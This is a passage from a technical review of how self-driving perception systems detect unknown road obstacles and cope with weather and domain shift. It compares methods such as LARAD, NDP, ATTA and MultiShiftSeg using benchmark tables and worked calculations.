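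Mu and colleagues added training data in stages and measured AP on RoadAnomaly. With pasted COCO objects alone, AP was 89.4%. Adding KITTI-AR, a set of realistic road anomalies, raised it to 92.1%, and then adding Logic-6K raised it to 94.1%. The last gain supports their claim that layout matters, but it could also come from having 6,000 more training images. A fairer test would compare Logic-6K with 6,000 more COCO images.

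LARAD processes about 14 frames per second on an RTX 4090 graphics card. The paper lists RbA at 5.5, but on different hardware. LARAD is weak on small, isolated obstacles. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found it had an AP of 77.8% and an FPR95 of 11.6%, while PixOOD, a method that doesn't use pasted objects, had 93.6% and 0.5%. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to LARAD's reliance on context. Its input size may contribute, since shrinking a Cityscapes-sized image to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels halves the width of every object. The starting scores could be another cause, because if the segmentation network labels a crate as road with more than 90% confidence, the added queries gather nothing from the crate. LARAD also raised false alarms on a carriage and on distant mountains, because neither their texture nor their position had appeared in training.

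### The best current results

These scores on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks come from Mu and colleagues, except those for the two oldest methods, which come from Chan and colleagues, and those for VL-Anomaly, which come from He and colleagues. The VL-Anomaly scores are probably from the same test images, since the scores listed beside them for older methods match the official ones.

| Method | Outliers in training | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
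|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | None | 28.0% | 72.0% | 15.7% | 16.6% |
| Maximized Entropy (2021) | COCO objects | 85.5% | 15.0% | 85.1% | 0.8% |
| Mask2Anomaly (2023) | COCO objects | 88.7% | 14.6% | 93.3% | 0.2% |
| UNO (2024) | Pasted objects | 96.3% | 2.0% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| MultiShiftSeg (2024) | Generated images | 91.9% | 4.9% | 95.3% | 0.07% |
| UEM (2025) | Pasted objects | 95.6% | 4.7% | 94.4% | 0.1% |
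| PixOOD (2026) | None | 68.9% | 54.3% | 88.9% | 0.3% |
| VL-Anomaly (2026) | COCO objects | 95.1% | 3.5% | 91.0% | 0.6% |
| LARAD (2026) | COCO objects, KITTI-AR, Logic-6K | 96.6% | 2.5% | 90.6% | 0.07% |

An FPR95 of 0.07% is a good result even for rare objects. The road covers about 39% of an obstacle image, or 810,000 pixels, so this rate falsely flags roughly 570 road pixels per image. About 80% of all flagged pixels lie on obstacles. RbA without pasted objects has a rate of 3.33%, so it falsely flags 27,000 road pixels per image, and only 8% of its flagged pixels lie on obstacles.

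Progress on the obstacle track has nearly stopped. The best AP among the 25 entries that Shoeb and colleagues compared in 2025 was 95.1%, from RbA with pasted objects, and the best in the newer list is 95.3%. Mu and colleagues give RbA only 91.8%, a difference larger than most of the gaps between the leading methods. On the anomaly track, which has 100 test images, LARAD is 0.3 points ahead of UNO, a method two years older. Shoeb and colleagues considered the existing benchmarks saturated and asked for new ones with moving and partly hidden objects.

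Object-level scores leave more room for improvement than pixel-level scores. In the 2025 comparison, RbA led the obstacle track by AP but had an average F1 of only 57.4%. LR, which takes whole segments from the foundation model Segment Anything, had the best F1 at 78.4%, followed closely by UNO at 77.7%. On the cleaned LostAndFound set, PixOOD led by AP at 85.1% but had an F1 of only 44.4%, compared with 72.6% for LR. Mu and colleagues report only pixel measures for LARAD, the newest method, so it isn't clear whether it finds more objects than UNO or just outlines the large ones better.

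### Whether pasted objects give away the test

COCO has labelled outlines for sofas, dogs, horses, suitcases and teddy bears. The anomaly track contains animals, and the obstacle track contains stuffed toys. A detector trained on pasted COCO objects may therefore have learned to recognise some of its test objects, in which case it would be recognising a longer list of known objects rather than detecting unknown ones. Shoeb and colleagues ask whether such objects still count as out-of-distribution, and warn of overfitting to the examples.

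Supporters reply that the model learns a general notion of an object that doesn't belong on the street. No test image appears in training, and the obstacle track also includes sleighs and tree stumps, for which COCO has no class. The results with Logic-6K fit this reply, since its objects come from Cityscapes, yet using them improved detection on photographs of other things.

A comparison on a single network shows how much pasted objects contribute. Shoeb and colleagues trained the same DINOv2 network with and without COCO outliers and used entropy as the score both times:

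| Training | Obstacle track, AP | FPR95 | F1 | LostAndFound, AP | FPR95 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 42.7% | 4.3% | 15.0% | 36.9% | 14.9% | 30.4% |
| COCO outliers | 81.5% | 1.0% | 38.9% | 85.4% | 1.2% | 58.8% |

AP roughly doubles on both sets. The benefit is smaller for a score that already works better. Training on pasted objects raised RbA's AP on the obstacle track from 87.9% to 95.1%. It doesn't guarantee a good result, since PEBAL also trains on pasted objects and had an AP of only 5.0% on that track.

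This comparison shows that training on outliers helps, but not why, because the scores combine test objects that resemble something in COCO with objects that don't. Methods trained without outliers give mixed evidence. PixOOD learns only the normal range of DINOv2 features within each Cityscapes class, and it leads on LostAndFound, so pasted objects are not necessary for finding debris on a German street. However, its FPR95 is 54.3% on the anomaly track's web photographs. Maskomaly reaches an AP of 93.4% on that track without training on outliers, but its developers ran experiments to select the masks that respond to anomalies, which also uses some knowledge of what anomalies look like.

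Training on pasted objects may also teach a detector to recognise signs of pasting, such as sharp edges, the wrong light or an impossible size. Mask2Anomaly has an AP of 95.2% on Fishyscapes Static, where the test objects are also pasted. On the real objects in Fishyscapes Lost & Found, its AP is between 46% and 69%, depending on the paper. The real objects are also smaller, so pasting may not explain the whole gap. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their review because its objects are pasted.

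Developers could test the objection directly by removing whole categories from the pasted objects. They could train one detector with COCO's animals and one without, keep the number of pasted objects the same, and compare how many of the animals in the anomaly track each one finds. Shoeb and colleagues found little research on how the choice of outliers affects detection. The usual test sets have only 7 to 31 types of object, which leaves few categories for such a comparison.

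## Avoiding, naming and learning unknown objects

An anomaly score can mark the sofa in the lane as unfamiliar, but it doesn't give the sofa's distance or height. A car needs both to drive around the sofa, and it can measure both without identifying it. A name becomes useful later, when the car has to predict what an object will do or developers want to add the object to the class list.

### Height above the road

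A stereo camera takes two pictures from slightly different positions. A point at distance Z shifts between them by the disparity

d = fB/Z

where f is the focal length in pixels and B the distance between the lenses. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging for Autonomous Driving* (2026) stresses that the disparity depends only on matching a point in both views, so measuring depth requires no recognition.

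On a flat road, disparity shrinks steadily towards the horizon because each higher row of pixels shows more distant asphalt. On the front of a box, it stays constant. If the camera is at height h, the disparity at the top of a box of height H exceeds that of bare road in the same row by

Δd = (B/h) · (fH/Z)

*Lost and Found* (Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, 2016) used a stereo camera with a focal length of 2,300 pixels and lenses 21 cm apart. If the camera was mounted 1.2 metres above the road, the shift between the left and right images at the top of a 5 cm obstacle differs from that of a flat road by 1 pixel at 20 metres and 0.4 pixels at 50 metres.

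Pinggera and colleagues compare two explanations for each small patch of the image. Either the patch lies on a surface angled roughly like a road, or it lies on a steep one. For each explanation, their method finds the plane that best maps the left picture onto the right. It reports an obstacle if

ln p(I | obstacle) − ln p(I | free space) > ln γ

where I is the pair of images and γ a threshold. Each patch gets its own test, so the road doesn't have to be flat overall. The method detected obstacles 5 cm high at 20 metres with few false alarms, at up to 20 frames per second. It gives no answer for patches with too little texture to match.

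The main weakness of stereo is still its short range. *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera* (2025) used two commercial cameras a fixed distance apart and could detect obstacles only within 10 to 15 metres. A car braking at 7 m/s² from 50 km/h needs about 14 metres to stop, even if it reacts instantly. *Object-Centric Stereo Ranging* reports that computing depth for every pixel fails badly at long range, and matches a template for each object instead. That presumably requires a detector to find the object first, so at the distances a fast car needs, stereo would no longer be able to detect obstacles without recognising them.

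LiDAR measures positions directly. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026) describes the basic method, which keeps the points above the road surface and groups neighbouring ones into possible objects. One version detects objects as small as 10 litres, about the volume of a 22 cm cube, but assumes that the ground is nearly flat and fills most of the scan. This assumption suits a sensor fixed at one crossing. If the road starts to climb at 2% just ahead of a moving car, its surface 50 metres away is a metre above the plane of the car's wheels, so a method that uses a fixed ground plane would detect the road as an obstacle.

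### Flat, distant and harmless objects

A height threshold ignores flat objects. Pinggera and colleagues treated some objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of their results. This is reasonable for a thin piece of wood, but not for one with nails sticking out of it. Methods that learn the appearance of the road could flag the wood, but they also flag harmless patches and stains.

Small objects can fall between laser beams. If neighbouring beams are 0.35 degrees apart, the gap between them is 12 cm at 20 metres and 31 cm at 50 metres, so a brick may receive no points. Slender objects also receive few points. With the 128-beam roadside LiDAR in *MR-LiDAR* (2026), a bicycle at 20 metres received about as many points as a car at 40 metres.

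The opposite error is to brake for something harmless. Exhaust steam reflects laser pulses, and a plastic bag has a surface like any other object. Geometry gives an object's shape and position but not its weight. Radar helps only a little, because a weak echo may come from a bag or from something dangerous. According to the level-crossing survey, radar can fail to detect rocks, jerrycans and even children.

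### Filled and free space

An occupancy grid divides the space around the car into cells and stores the probability that something fills each one. *Computer Vision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) describes early versions that used stereo images and then traced the border between free and occupied cells. A common way to combine measurements is to add their log-odds:

l ← l + log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of occupancy that one measurement suggests. A cell starts at l = 0, which means 50%. If each laser return suggests 70%, three returns raise the cell to 93%. A pulse that passes through the cell lowers the probability, so a drifting cloud of steam soon disappears from the grid. Cells hidden behind a parked van stay at 50%, meaning unknown rather than free.

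Newer systems use a network trained to predict occupancy, often from cameras alone. The network combines features from all the cameras into a three-dimensional grid and labels each small cube, or voxel, as free or filled. Its training labels usually come from LiDAR scans combined over many frames. The laser points mark a dog's voxels as filled even if nobody has drawn a box around the dog. A running dog is harder to label this way because combining the scans smears it into a streak.

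Learned occupancy networks still depend partly on familiar objects. A camera network estimates depth partly from appearance, so it can misplace or miss a shape that was not in its training data. Voxel size also limits detail. If voxels are 40 cm wide, a brick shares one with the road beneath it. Many occupancy networks assign each filled voxel a known class. That class will be wrong for a sofa, but a planner can ignore the class and still avoid the space.

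### Unknown objects in LiDAR scans

Most tests of anomaly scores use camera images. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) published what they believe is the first open dataset of road anomalies with detailed labels for LiDAR points. They recorded 70 sequences with unknown objects, using a car with eight cameras and a 128-beam LiDAR. For 68 of these, they placed objects such as buckets, chairs and surfboards on quiet roads, with a spotter at each end to warn of traffic. The other two show objects found on public roads. They chose objects that don't appear in the training data, even in catch-all categories such as "other object".

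In the validation set, only about 45 of the roughly 100,000 points in a scan lie on unknown objects, so random scoring would have an AP of about 0.05%. The best baseline on the 51 test sequences, an ensemble of three networks, reached an AP of 5.2% with an FPR95 of 58%. RbA, which had an AP of 87.9% on the camera obstacle track without pasted objects, reached only 0.8%. Nekrasov and colleagues found that the networks often gave unknown objects a known class with high confidence. In one scan, a chair on the road was classified as "other vehicle".

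Later methods improved on this quickly. *Relative Energy Learning for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) introduced REL, which trains on artificial outliers. LIDO, from *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), models the features of each known class. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *ReinSeg*, added camera images to LIDO. The largest gain came from NDP, a LiDAR-only method by Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*. These are results on the validation sequences:

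| Method | Sensors | AP | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum logit | LiDAR | 2.0% | 68.8% |
| Ensemble | LiDAR | 6.9% | 37.3% |
| REL | LiDAR | 10.7% | 11.6% |
| LIDO | LiDAR | 27.5% | 34.9% |
| ReinSeg | LiDAR and cameras | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| NDP | LiDAR | 74.2% | 1.4% |

NDP creates artificial obstacles by selecting a patch of road points, applying a smooth random pattern to it and raising the points where the pattern is strongest. It labels the largest raised area as unknown. NDP also learns the typical pattern of class scores and uses it to adjust the anomaly score, because rare classes such as bicycles otherwise tend to be scored as unfamiliar.

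Training only on leftover objects such as rubbish bins gave an AP of 2.1%, while training on the lumps without the leftovers gave 67.1%. The lumps resemble no particular object, so the objection that pasted COCO objects reveal what the test contains does not apply to NDP. However, NDP may have learned mainly to detect anything that sticks up from the road. If so, it would also be weak on flat debris, as geometric methods are.

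On the test sequences, NDP had an AP of 61.3% and an FPR95 of 3.3%, which is still about 3,300 false points per scan. It found only 25.6% of the objects, counting an object as found if the predicted points overlapped it with an IoU above 50%. Maximum logit found 26.1%, but the published recall and F1 scores imply that only about 1% of the objects it reported were real, compared with about 40% for NDP.

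ReinSeg's result is weak evidence for adding cameras. For each occupied patch of ground, the method looks up related features in the eight camera images and limits their effect to 10% of the size of the LiDAR features. Without that limit, AP fell to 18.4%. With every camera blacked out, the method still beat LIDO by at least 6 points, so most of its 8-point gain comes from further training on STU's scans, not from the images. Zhang and colleagues also leave NDP out of their comparison.

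### Names from outside the list

A lump of points above the road could be a dog or a cardboard box. Open-vocabulary models can suggest a name because they compare images with text. Most build on networks such as CLIP, which gives an image and its description similar vectors. For a region with vector g and a phrase with vector f, the similarity is

s = gᵀf / (‖g‖ ‖f‖)

Adding a class requires a new phrase but no retraining. *YOLO-UniOW* (2024) tests its detector on 1,203 categories, compared with the 19 in Cityscapes, and also tests how well it reports unknown objects in street scenes.

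Someone still has to think of the right phrase and put it on the list. Suppose a sofa has a similarity of 0.30 with "sofa", 0.22 with "car" and 0.18 with "road". CLIP multiplies these values by about 100 before applying softmax, so "sofa" gets a probability of 99.97%. If "sofa" is not on the list, "car" gets 98%. A longer list makes this error rarer but doesn't remove it. Adding general phrases, as Yan and Elger did, can help flag the sofa, but it doesn't tell the planner what an object might do.

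Vision-language models can describe an image without a list of object names. They base each word on the image and on the words already written, so they can invent objects. After "a cyclist is waiting at the", the words "traffic light" are likely even if the picture has none. In 2023, Li, Du and colleagues found this pattern in everyday photographs, where models often confirmed that an object was present when it was not, if it usually appears alongside the objects in the picture.

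Recent driving results don't yet strongly support relying on vision-language models. Yan and Elger's CLIP check gave mixed results, and in *ExceptionDrive* a planner built on a vision-language model entered hazard areas about as often as a planner from 2022. Neither test measured how many objects the model missed or invented per hour of driving. Comparing the model's description with geometry would catch some invented objects, such as a mattress reported where LiDAR shows bare road.

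Running time is another obstacle to naming objects during a drive. ReinSeg, which produces no text, takes 45.9 milliseconds per scan on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card that draws more power than most cars can supply for one task. If a vision-language model needed 20 milliseconds per word, a 30-word description would take 0.6 seconds, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 18 metres. Naming objects after the drive avoids this time limit.

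### Searching the recordings for a dog

*Have We Ever Encountered This Before?* (Shoeb, Chan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a hypothetical accident in which a self-driving car hits a dog. Investigators want every earlier recording of a dog, but they can't search by label because the perception model has no dog class. Shoeb and colleagues built a system that finds these recordings in three steps.

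The first step flags unknown objects in single frames with RbA. A small model then removes likely false alarms, based on features such as the size and position of each flagged region. The system also fills the holes in the predicted road area and discards any flagged region outside it, so it should ignore a dog on the pavement but still detect one in the lane.

Next, a tracker links regions in consecutive frames if they overlap and their centres are close together. It discards tracks shorter than ten frames (0.4 seconds at 25 frames per second). It has no model of motion. If a dog 60 pixels wide moves 20 pixels sideways between frames, the two regions have an IoU of 0.5. If it moves 60 pixels, they no longer overlap and the track may break.

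Finally, CLIP computes a vector for each cut-out picture of the dog. When an investigator types "dog", the system compares the word with every picture and ranks each track by its best match, so a clear view at 10 metres also retrieves the earlier frames in which the dog was a brown smudge. Searching whole frames worked much worse because the dog fills only a small part of them.

The test videos come from Maag, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Two Video Data Sets for Tracking and Retrieval of Out of Distribution*. SOS has 20 real videos that approach stationary obstacles from 20 metres away, WOS has 44 real videos, mostly of moving things such as dogs and balls, and CWL has 26 simulated ones. The table gives the average precision of the search:

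| Videos | Full system | With a perfect road outline | Without the false-alarm filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOS | 52.4% | 65.0% | 24.3% |
| WOS | 58.8% | 64.6% | 32.6% |
| CWL | 37.5% | 40.9% | 36.0% |

RbA's pixel-level AP on these videos was between 87% and 94%, so good anomaly scores did not guarantee a good search. Many false alarms came from objects on the pavement that the system had included in the road area. They also disrupted tracking, which Shoeb and colleagues measured as

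MOTA = 1 − (misses + false alarms + identity changes) / true objects

On SOS, the full system scored 0.36. Without the false-alarm filter, it scored −1.57, which means it made more than two and a half errors for every true object.

The search also covers only what the first step flagged. If RbA fails to flag brown dogs on wet leaves, recordings of them never enter the database, and the new training set will lack the dog examples that would help the model most. Developers can check for this by having people review a random sample of unflagged video.

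### Adding the class without losing others

Annotators now outline the dogs and decide whether the new class should be "dog" or "animal". They also have to find and label the dogs in the old training images, because the detector would otherwise learn to treat some dogs as objects and others as background. Developers should put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, because neighbouring frames of the same dog in both would inflate the test results. *Mcity Data Engine* (2025) uses open-vocabulary models to select training data, so that developers can repeat this process.

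The retrained network needs an additional output for the dog. Training on dog images alone would change weights that other classes depend on, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers therefore mix in old images, and they can add a penalty for departing from the old model's answers:

L = L_labels + λ · KL(p_old ‖ p_new)

KL measures the difference between the old and new models' class probabilities, here over the old classes only, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too high, the new model may keep labelling the dog "person" because the old model did.

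Mean IoU (mIoU) can barely change even when a model gets much worse at recognizing one of the old classes. If the IoU for bicycles falls by 19 points and the other 18 Cityscapes classes stay the same, mIoU falls by only 1 point. Developers need to compare each class separately, at night and in rain as well as in daylight.

In the STU experiments, Li and colleagues measured panoptic quality, which combines how many objects a model finds with how well it outlines them. Grouping the leftover objects into one extra class cut the score on known classes from 52.7% to 27.0%. NDP kept the score at 52.4%, helped by a separate branch that learns only the known classes, but NDP does not learn to name new objects.

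Retraining can also make a model worse at detecting other unknown objects. When Zhang and colleagues let ReinSeg's LiDAR network change during training, its mIoU on known classes rose from 53.4% to 79.3% and its AP for unknown objects rose by 4 points. But its FPR95, the false-positive rate at 95% recall, rose from 10.6% to 51.8%. A model retrained to recognize dogs could therefore pass every test on its old classes and still produce many more false alarms when set to catch nearly all unknown objects.

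### How a new road user will move

The retrained model can find and name a dog, but the prediction module still has no data on how dogs behave near traffic. The retrieved tracks provide some data once developers convert them from pixels to metres and subtract the car's own movement. However, tracks of a few dozen dogs on leads are little help in predicting how a dog that has run away will move.

Without such data, the module can use physical limits instead. Suppose a dog runs at 3 m/s and can accelerate at up to 4 m/s² in any direction. At constant velocity it would travel 6 metres in two seconds, but by accelerating it could end up anywhere within ½ · 4 · 2² = 8 metres of that point. This circle covers most of a street, so a car that stayed out of it would have to slow down or stop for nearly every dog it met.

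Naming a new kind of object can narrow the range of movements to predict if it moves like a familiar one. For example, the prediction module could use its bicycle model for an electric scooter. But a delivery robot may wait at the kerb for a remote operator and then cross the road, and none of the usual classes behaves like that.

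## When conditions change and unknown objects appear together

A sofa can also lie in the lane at night or in heavy rain. The perception model then has to recognise the road, cars and people despite their changed appearance, while the anomaly score has to distinguish the sofa from them. Developers can train a model for either task, but training for one can make the other harder.

### Why the two goals conflict

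Robust training teaches a model to give the same answer when a familiar object looks different, but anomaly detection relies on unfamiliar looks to raise the anomaly score. Suppose this score measures only how much a patch's texture differs from dry asphalt. A wet road with reflected tail lights differs by 4, and a grey carpet lying in the lane differs by 5. A threshold of 3 flags both, so ordinary wet road triggers a false alarm.

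Developers could instead train the model on altered images until it accepts differences of up to 6 as road. The model then labels the wet asphalt correctly, but it also labels the carpet "road". A threshold of 4.5 would separate the two only until heavier rain raised the asphalt's difference above 4.5. To separate them reliably, the model must also use a feature that rain changes less, such as the carpet's outline.

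Gao, Li and colleagues (2024) measured both sides of this conflict in *Generalize or Detect?*, using ACDC-POC, a set of 200 validation images from ACDC to which an inpainting model added unknown objects. All the networks below use the DeepLabv3+ design and learned the known classes from Cityscapes. AP and FPR95 measure detection of unknown objects, and mIoU measures segmentation of known classes.

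| Training | AP | FPR95 | mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.9% | 55.5% | 46.9% |
| Random changes of colour, blur and contrast | 2.1% | 72.8% | 48.6% |
| RobustNet | 4.4% | 62.7% | 47.4% |
| PEBAL, with pasted objects | 20.7% | 14.4% | 45.6% |
| RPL, with pasted objects | 77.8% | 1.2% | 46.4% |
| Outlier training plus random changes | 80.7% | 1.3% | 46.8% |
| Method of Gao and colleagues | 82.4% | 1.0% | 54.1% |

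The random changes improve mIoU by 1.7 points but raise FPR95 from 55.5% to 72.8%. Training on pasted objects lowers FPR95 but reduces mIoU, though only by 0.5 to 1.3 points. Some methods can improve both measures. On MUAD, a set of simulated street images, RobustNet achieved an mIoU of 32.2%, compared with 29.5% for standard training, and an FPR95 of 58.6%, compared with 72.8%.

The conflict also occurs in image classifiers. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), outlier exposure helped a small classifier detect most new classes but made it significantly worse at recognising familiar classes in altered images. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) had already concluded that detectors meant to find new classes responded mostly to changes in appearance. They do well when the test images of new classes also look different overall, but much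 worse when images of familiar classes change in appearance.

Gao and colleagues found that models trained with both outliers and random image changes still tended to give high anomaly scores to cars in unusual colours and pedestrians in unusual clothes. These differences affect a single object, whereas fog or a colour filter alters the whole image.

### Adapting before scoring

An earlier method, *ATTA*, adapts the model to the current image before looking for unknown objects. Gao, Yan and He (2023) first measured how much changed conditions harm existing anomaly scores. They added smog, colour shifts and blur to 30 images from Fishyscapes Static, leaving the streets and pasted objects unchanged. PEBAL's FPR95 rose from 1.5% to 97.2%, and the maximum softmax score's FPR95 rose from 24% to 100%.

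ATTA processes each image in six steps:

1. In every batch-normalisation layer, it compares the mean and standard deviation of the current image with the averages stored during training. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two normal distributions, which is zero when they match.
2. It adds up the divergences and converts the sum into a probability P that the image comes from an unfamiliar domain.
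3. It normalises with a blend of both sets of statistics. The blended mean is P·μ(x) + (1 − P)·μ_train, and the variance follows the same rule.
4. The network computes an anomaly score for every pixel, and ATTA fits two bell curves to the scores. The lower curve stands for familiar pixels and the higher one for unknown objects. From these curves, ATTA derives an outlier probability for each pixel.
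5. Pixels with a probability below 0.3 get the pseudo-label "familiar", and those above 0.6 get "unknown". One training step then makes the final part of the network more decisive about both groups.
6. Before the next image, the network returns to its original weights.

The batch-normalised channel from the earlier example had a stored mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 0.15 and 0.08 at night. Its KL divergence is

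ln(0.2/0.08) + (0.08² + 0.35²)/(2 · 0.2²) − 0.5 ≈ 2.0

An ordinary daytime image with a mean of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.19 has a divergence of about 0.01. If P is 0.9 for the night image, the blended mean is 0.185 and the standard deviation is about 0.1. With a learned scale of 1 and an offset of 0, about a third of the night-time values now pass the ReLU, instead of six in a million.

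Steps 4 and 5 avoid Tent's main weakness, which is that it increases confidence in wrong answers as well as right ones. ATTA has an extra output for "unknown", so its confidence that a carpet is not road can increase. It also gives unknown pixels a larger weight because they are rare. If 99% of the labelled pixels are familiar and 1% are unknown, each unknown pixel counts 99 times as much as a familiar one.

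ATTA lowered PEBAL's FPR95 on the altered images from 97.2% to 2.9%. Tent did nearly as well, with 4.4%, but it reduced PEBAL's AP on the unaltered images from 92.1% to 82.4%, while ATTA raised it to 93.6%. Checking for an unfamiliar domain first therefore helps when conditions have not changed. Gao and colleagues chose ATTA's settings using the altered images, so the results on that set are probably too favourable.

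RoadAnomaly, the set of 60 web photographs, is a more independent test. On it, ATTA raised PEBAL's AP from 45.1% to 59.1% and lowered its FPR95 from 44.6% to 33.6%. Blending the statistics alone raised AP to 55.8%, which was most of the gain. ATTA helped less with weaker anomaly scores, and on images from LostAndFound it worsened the energy score's FPR95 from 41.8% to 43.3%.

The method is also less suited to current networks, because transformers with layer normalisation have no stored averages to compare or blend. LARAD reached an AP of 94.1% on RoadAnomaly without adapting to the current image. Step 4 may also cause errors in a street with no unknown object, because fitting two curves still splits the scores into two groups. The higher-scoring group might consist of shadows or distant cars, and step 5 would make the model more certain that they are unknown.

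### Training on both changes at once

The method in *Generalize or Detect?*, which other papers list as MultiShiftSeg, prepares the model before the drive. It starts with label maps from Cityscapes and pastes in the outline of an object that Cityscapes has no class for. ControlNet, an image generator that follows a given layout, then creates a complete street image from each map. A text prompt names one of 100 cities, one of five kinds of weather, and day or night. The new object and the changed conditions therefore appear in the same image, without the sharp edges that pasting in a photograph of the object would leave.

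The generator sometimes leaves out the object or paints a car in its place. To catch this, the developers outline the painted object with Segment Anything and reject the image if the IoU between the outline and the intended shape is below 0.7. They also reject objects that an existing segmentation model scores as too familiar. The accepted images double the size of the training set.

Training then compares three groups of pixels: familiar pixels in the original images, familiar pixels in the generated images, and unknown objects. If u_unknown and u_changed are the anomaly scores of an unknown pixel and a familiar pixel under changed conditions, one term of the loss is

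max(λ − (u_unknown − u_changed), 0)

With λ = 5, a carpet that scores 9 and a wet road that scores 6 give a loss of 2. The loss falls to zero once the gap between the two scores reaches 5. A similar term separates unknown objects from familiar pixels in the original images. A third term adds a loss when familiar pixels in a generated image score higher than those in the matching original.

The developers first use this loss to train only the layer that computes the anomaly score, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They then train the features too, adding the usual segmentation loss. For generated images, the segmentation loss ignores the 20% of pixels with the largest errors, since the image may not match the label there.

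Combining new objects and new conditions in one image helped. With Mask2Former as the network, AP on RoadAnomaly was 83.7% when the generated images contained only new objects. It rose to 87.6% when each image had either a new object or new conditions, and to 90.2% when each had both. When Gao and colleagues used the images in Mask2Anomaly's original training, without the new loss, AP rose from 79.7% to 85.5%, but FPR95 also rose, from 13.5% to 22.4%. With their own training, which included the new loss, FPR95 fell to 7.5%.

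On ACDC-POC, the DeepLabv3+ version improved mIoU by 7.8 points over RPL. mIoU rose from 24.4% to 35.4% at night but fell from 71.2% to 69.1% in fog. The night score is still low by current standards. On the ordinary ACDC night images, the same version scored 30.3%, compared with 57.9% for SIFR.

The AP results on ACDC-POC should be read with some caution because generative models produced both the new training images and the painted test objects, so a detector could learn to recognise traces of generation. That can't explain the gain on RoadAnomaly's real photographs or the better segmentation of real streets. But on the SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, the method made little difference to object detection. With Mask2Former, its average F1 was 48.7% on the anomaly track, compared with 48.6% for Mask2Anomaly, and 68.7% compared with 69.8% on the obstacle track.

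### Density models and averaged uncertainty

Schmidt and colleagues leave the conflict inside the model alone and use one detector for each kind of unfamiliar input. For unknown objects, they use two segmentation networks called U3HS and Prior2Former (P2F). These output a positive number κₖ for each class, which grows with the evidence for that class. The uncertainty of a pixel is

u = K / Σₖ κₖ

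where K is the number of classes. If all 19 values are 1, there is no evidence for any class and u is 1. If the value for road rises to 181, u falls to 19/199, or about 0.10.

To detect whole-image shifts, they average the U3HS encoder's features over all positions in the image and score the resulting vector with a Gaussian mixture or by its distance to the 50th-nearest training image. As a simpler alternative, they average the pixel uncertainties. The table gives each score's AUROC for separating shifted images from Cityscapes.

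| Shifted images | Gaussian mixture | Nearest neighbours | Average uncertainty, U3HS | Average uncertainty, P2F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDD, Indian roads | 99.8% | 99.8% | 9.5% | 70.2% |
| A2D2, German roads | 99.9% | 99.9% | 37.0% | 18.5% |
| ACDC, bad weather and night | 99.9% | 99.9% | 29.5% | 44.9% |
| Cityscapes with synthetic rain | 99.1% | 98.9% | 44.6% | 49.7% |
| Cityscapes with synthetic fog | 84.5% | 85.1% | 50.2% | 66.0% |

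In seven of the ten tests, averaged uncertainty did worse than chance. An AUROC of 9.5% means that U3HS usually assigned lower uncertainty to an Indian street than to a German one. Reversing the score would give 90.5% on IDD but only 49.8% on fog, and a developer wouldn't know beforehand whether to reverse it.

Schmidt and colleagues blame poor calibration and the loss of spatial information when uncertainty is averaged over an image. The content of the images may also matter. Suppose 80% of a Cityscapes image is road, sky and walls with an uncertainty of 0.05, and 20% is clutter with an uncertainty of 0.40. The average is 0.12. In another city, uncertainty is a fifth higher for both groups, but clutter fills only 10% of the image. The average is then 0.9 · 0.06 + 0.1 · 0.48, or about 0.10, so the image looks more familiar even though the model is less certain about both groups.

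### Lost cargo in fog

Schmidt and colleagues added three densities of synthetic fog to the LostAndFound images to test both kinds of shift together. The table combines these results with their fog tests on Cityscapes. Fog detection uses the Gaussian mixture.

| Fog density per metre | Fog detection on Cityscapes, AUROC | Fog detection on LostAndFound, AUROC | Unknown objects, U3HS, FPR95 | Unknown objects, P2F, FPR95 |
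|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| 0.005 | 67.8% | 60.5% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.01 | 87.2% | 70.3% | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| 0.02 | 98.5% | 88.2% | 40.8% | 17.6% |

Schmidt and colleagues argue that light fog is hard to detect because it is close to the training data, and that missing it matters less because it does little harm. Their segmentation results support this, with P2F reaching an mIoU of 75.8% in the lightest fog and 68.5% in the densest. They also report a strong correlation between fog detection and mIoU, but it is based on only three fog densities.

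U3HS's results on unknown objects contradict this argument. Its false alarm rate rises most in the lightest fog, which still leaves 78% of the contrast at 50 metres. The image-level monitor does little better than chance at detecting that fog, so it would give almost no warning that the object detector had become unreliable.

P2F hardly changes, and its AP rises slightly, from 66.6% in clear air to 69.6% in the densest fog, possibly because fog hides distant background that would otherwise cause false alarms. Whether a combined shift is harmful therefore depends on the network, and test results for one object detector can't be applied to another. Synthetic fog also leaves out wet roads, glare and the effects of poor light, so the test covers only a small part of the possible combined shifts.

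### One monitor or two

These experiments support using separate scores for whole-image shifts and unknown objects. Density models detected most whole-image shifts, but averaged pixel uncertainty did not. The pixel scores from the same networks can still locate unknown objects.

The density model averages over the image, which makes small objects hard to detect. Suppose the encoder describes an image at 2,048 positions. Light rain that changes a feature by 0.5 everywhere moves the average by 0.5. A sofa that changes it by 5 at 40 positions moves the average by only 0.1, and a brick that causes the same change at 2 positions moves it by 0.005. Schmidt and colleagues observed this limit when they covered part of the image with a box of white pixels to imitate a sensor failure. Their detector was unreliable for boxes smaller than 0.7% of the image area. In a Cityscapes frame that is nearly 15,000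 pixels, far more than a brick covers even at close range.

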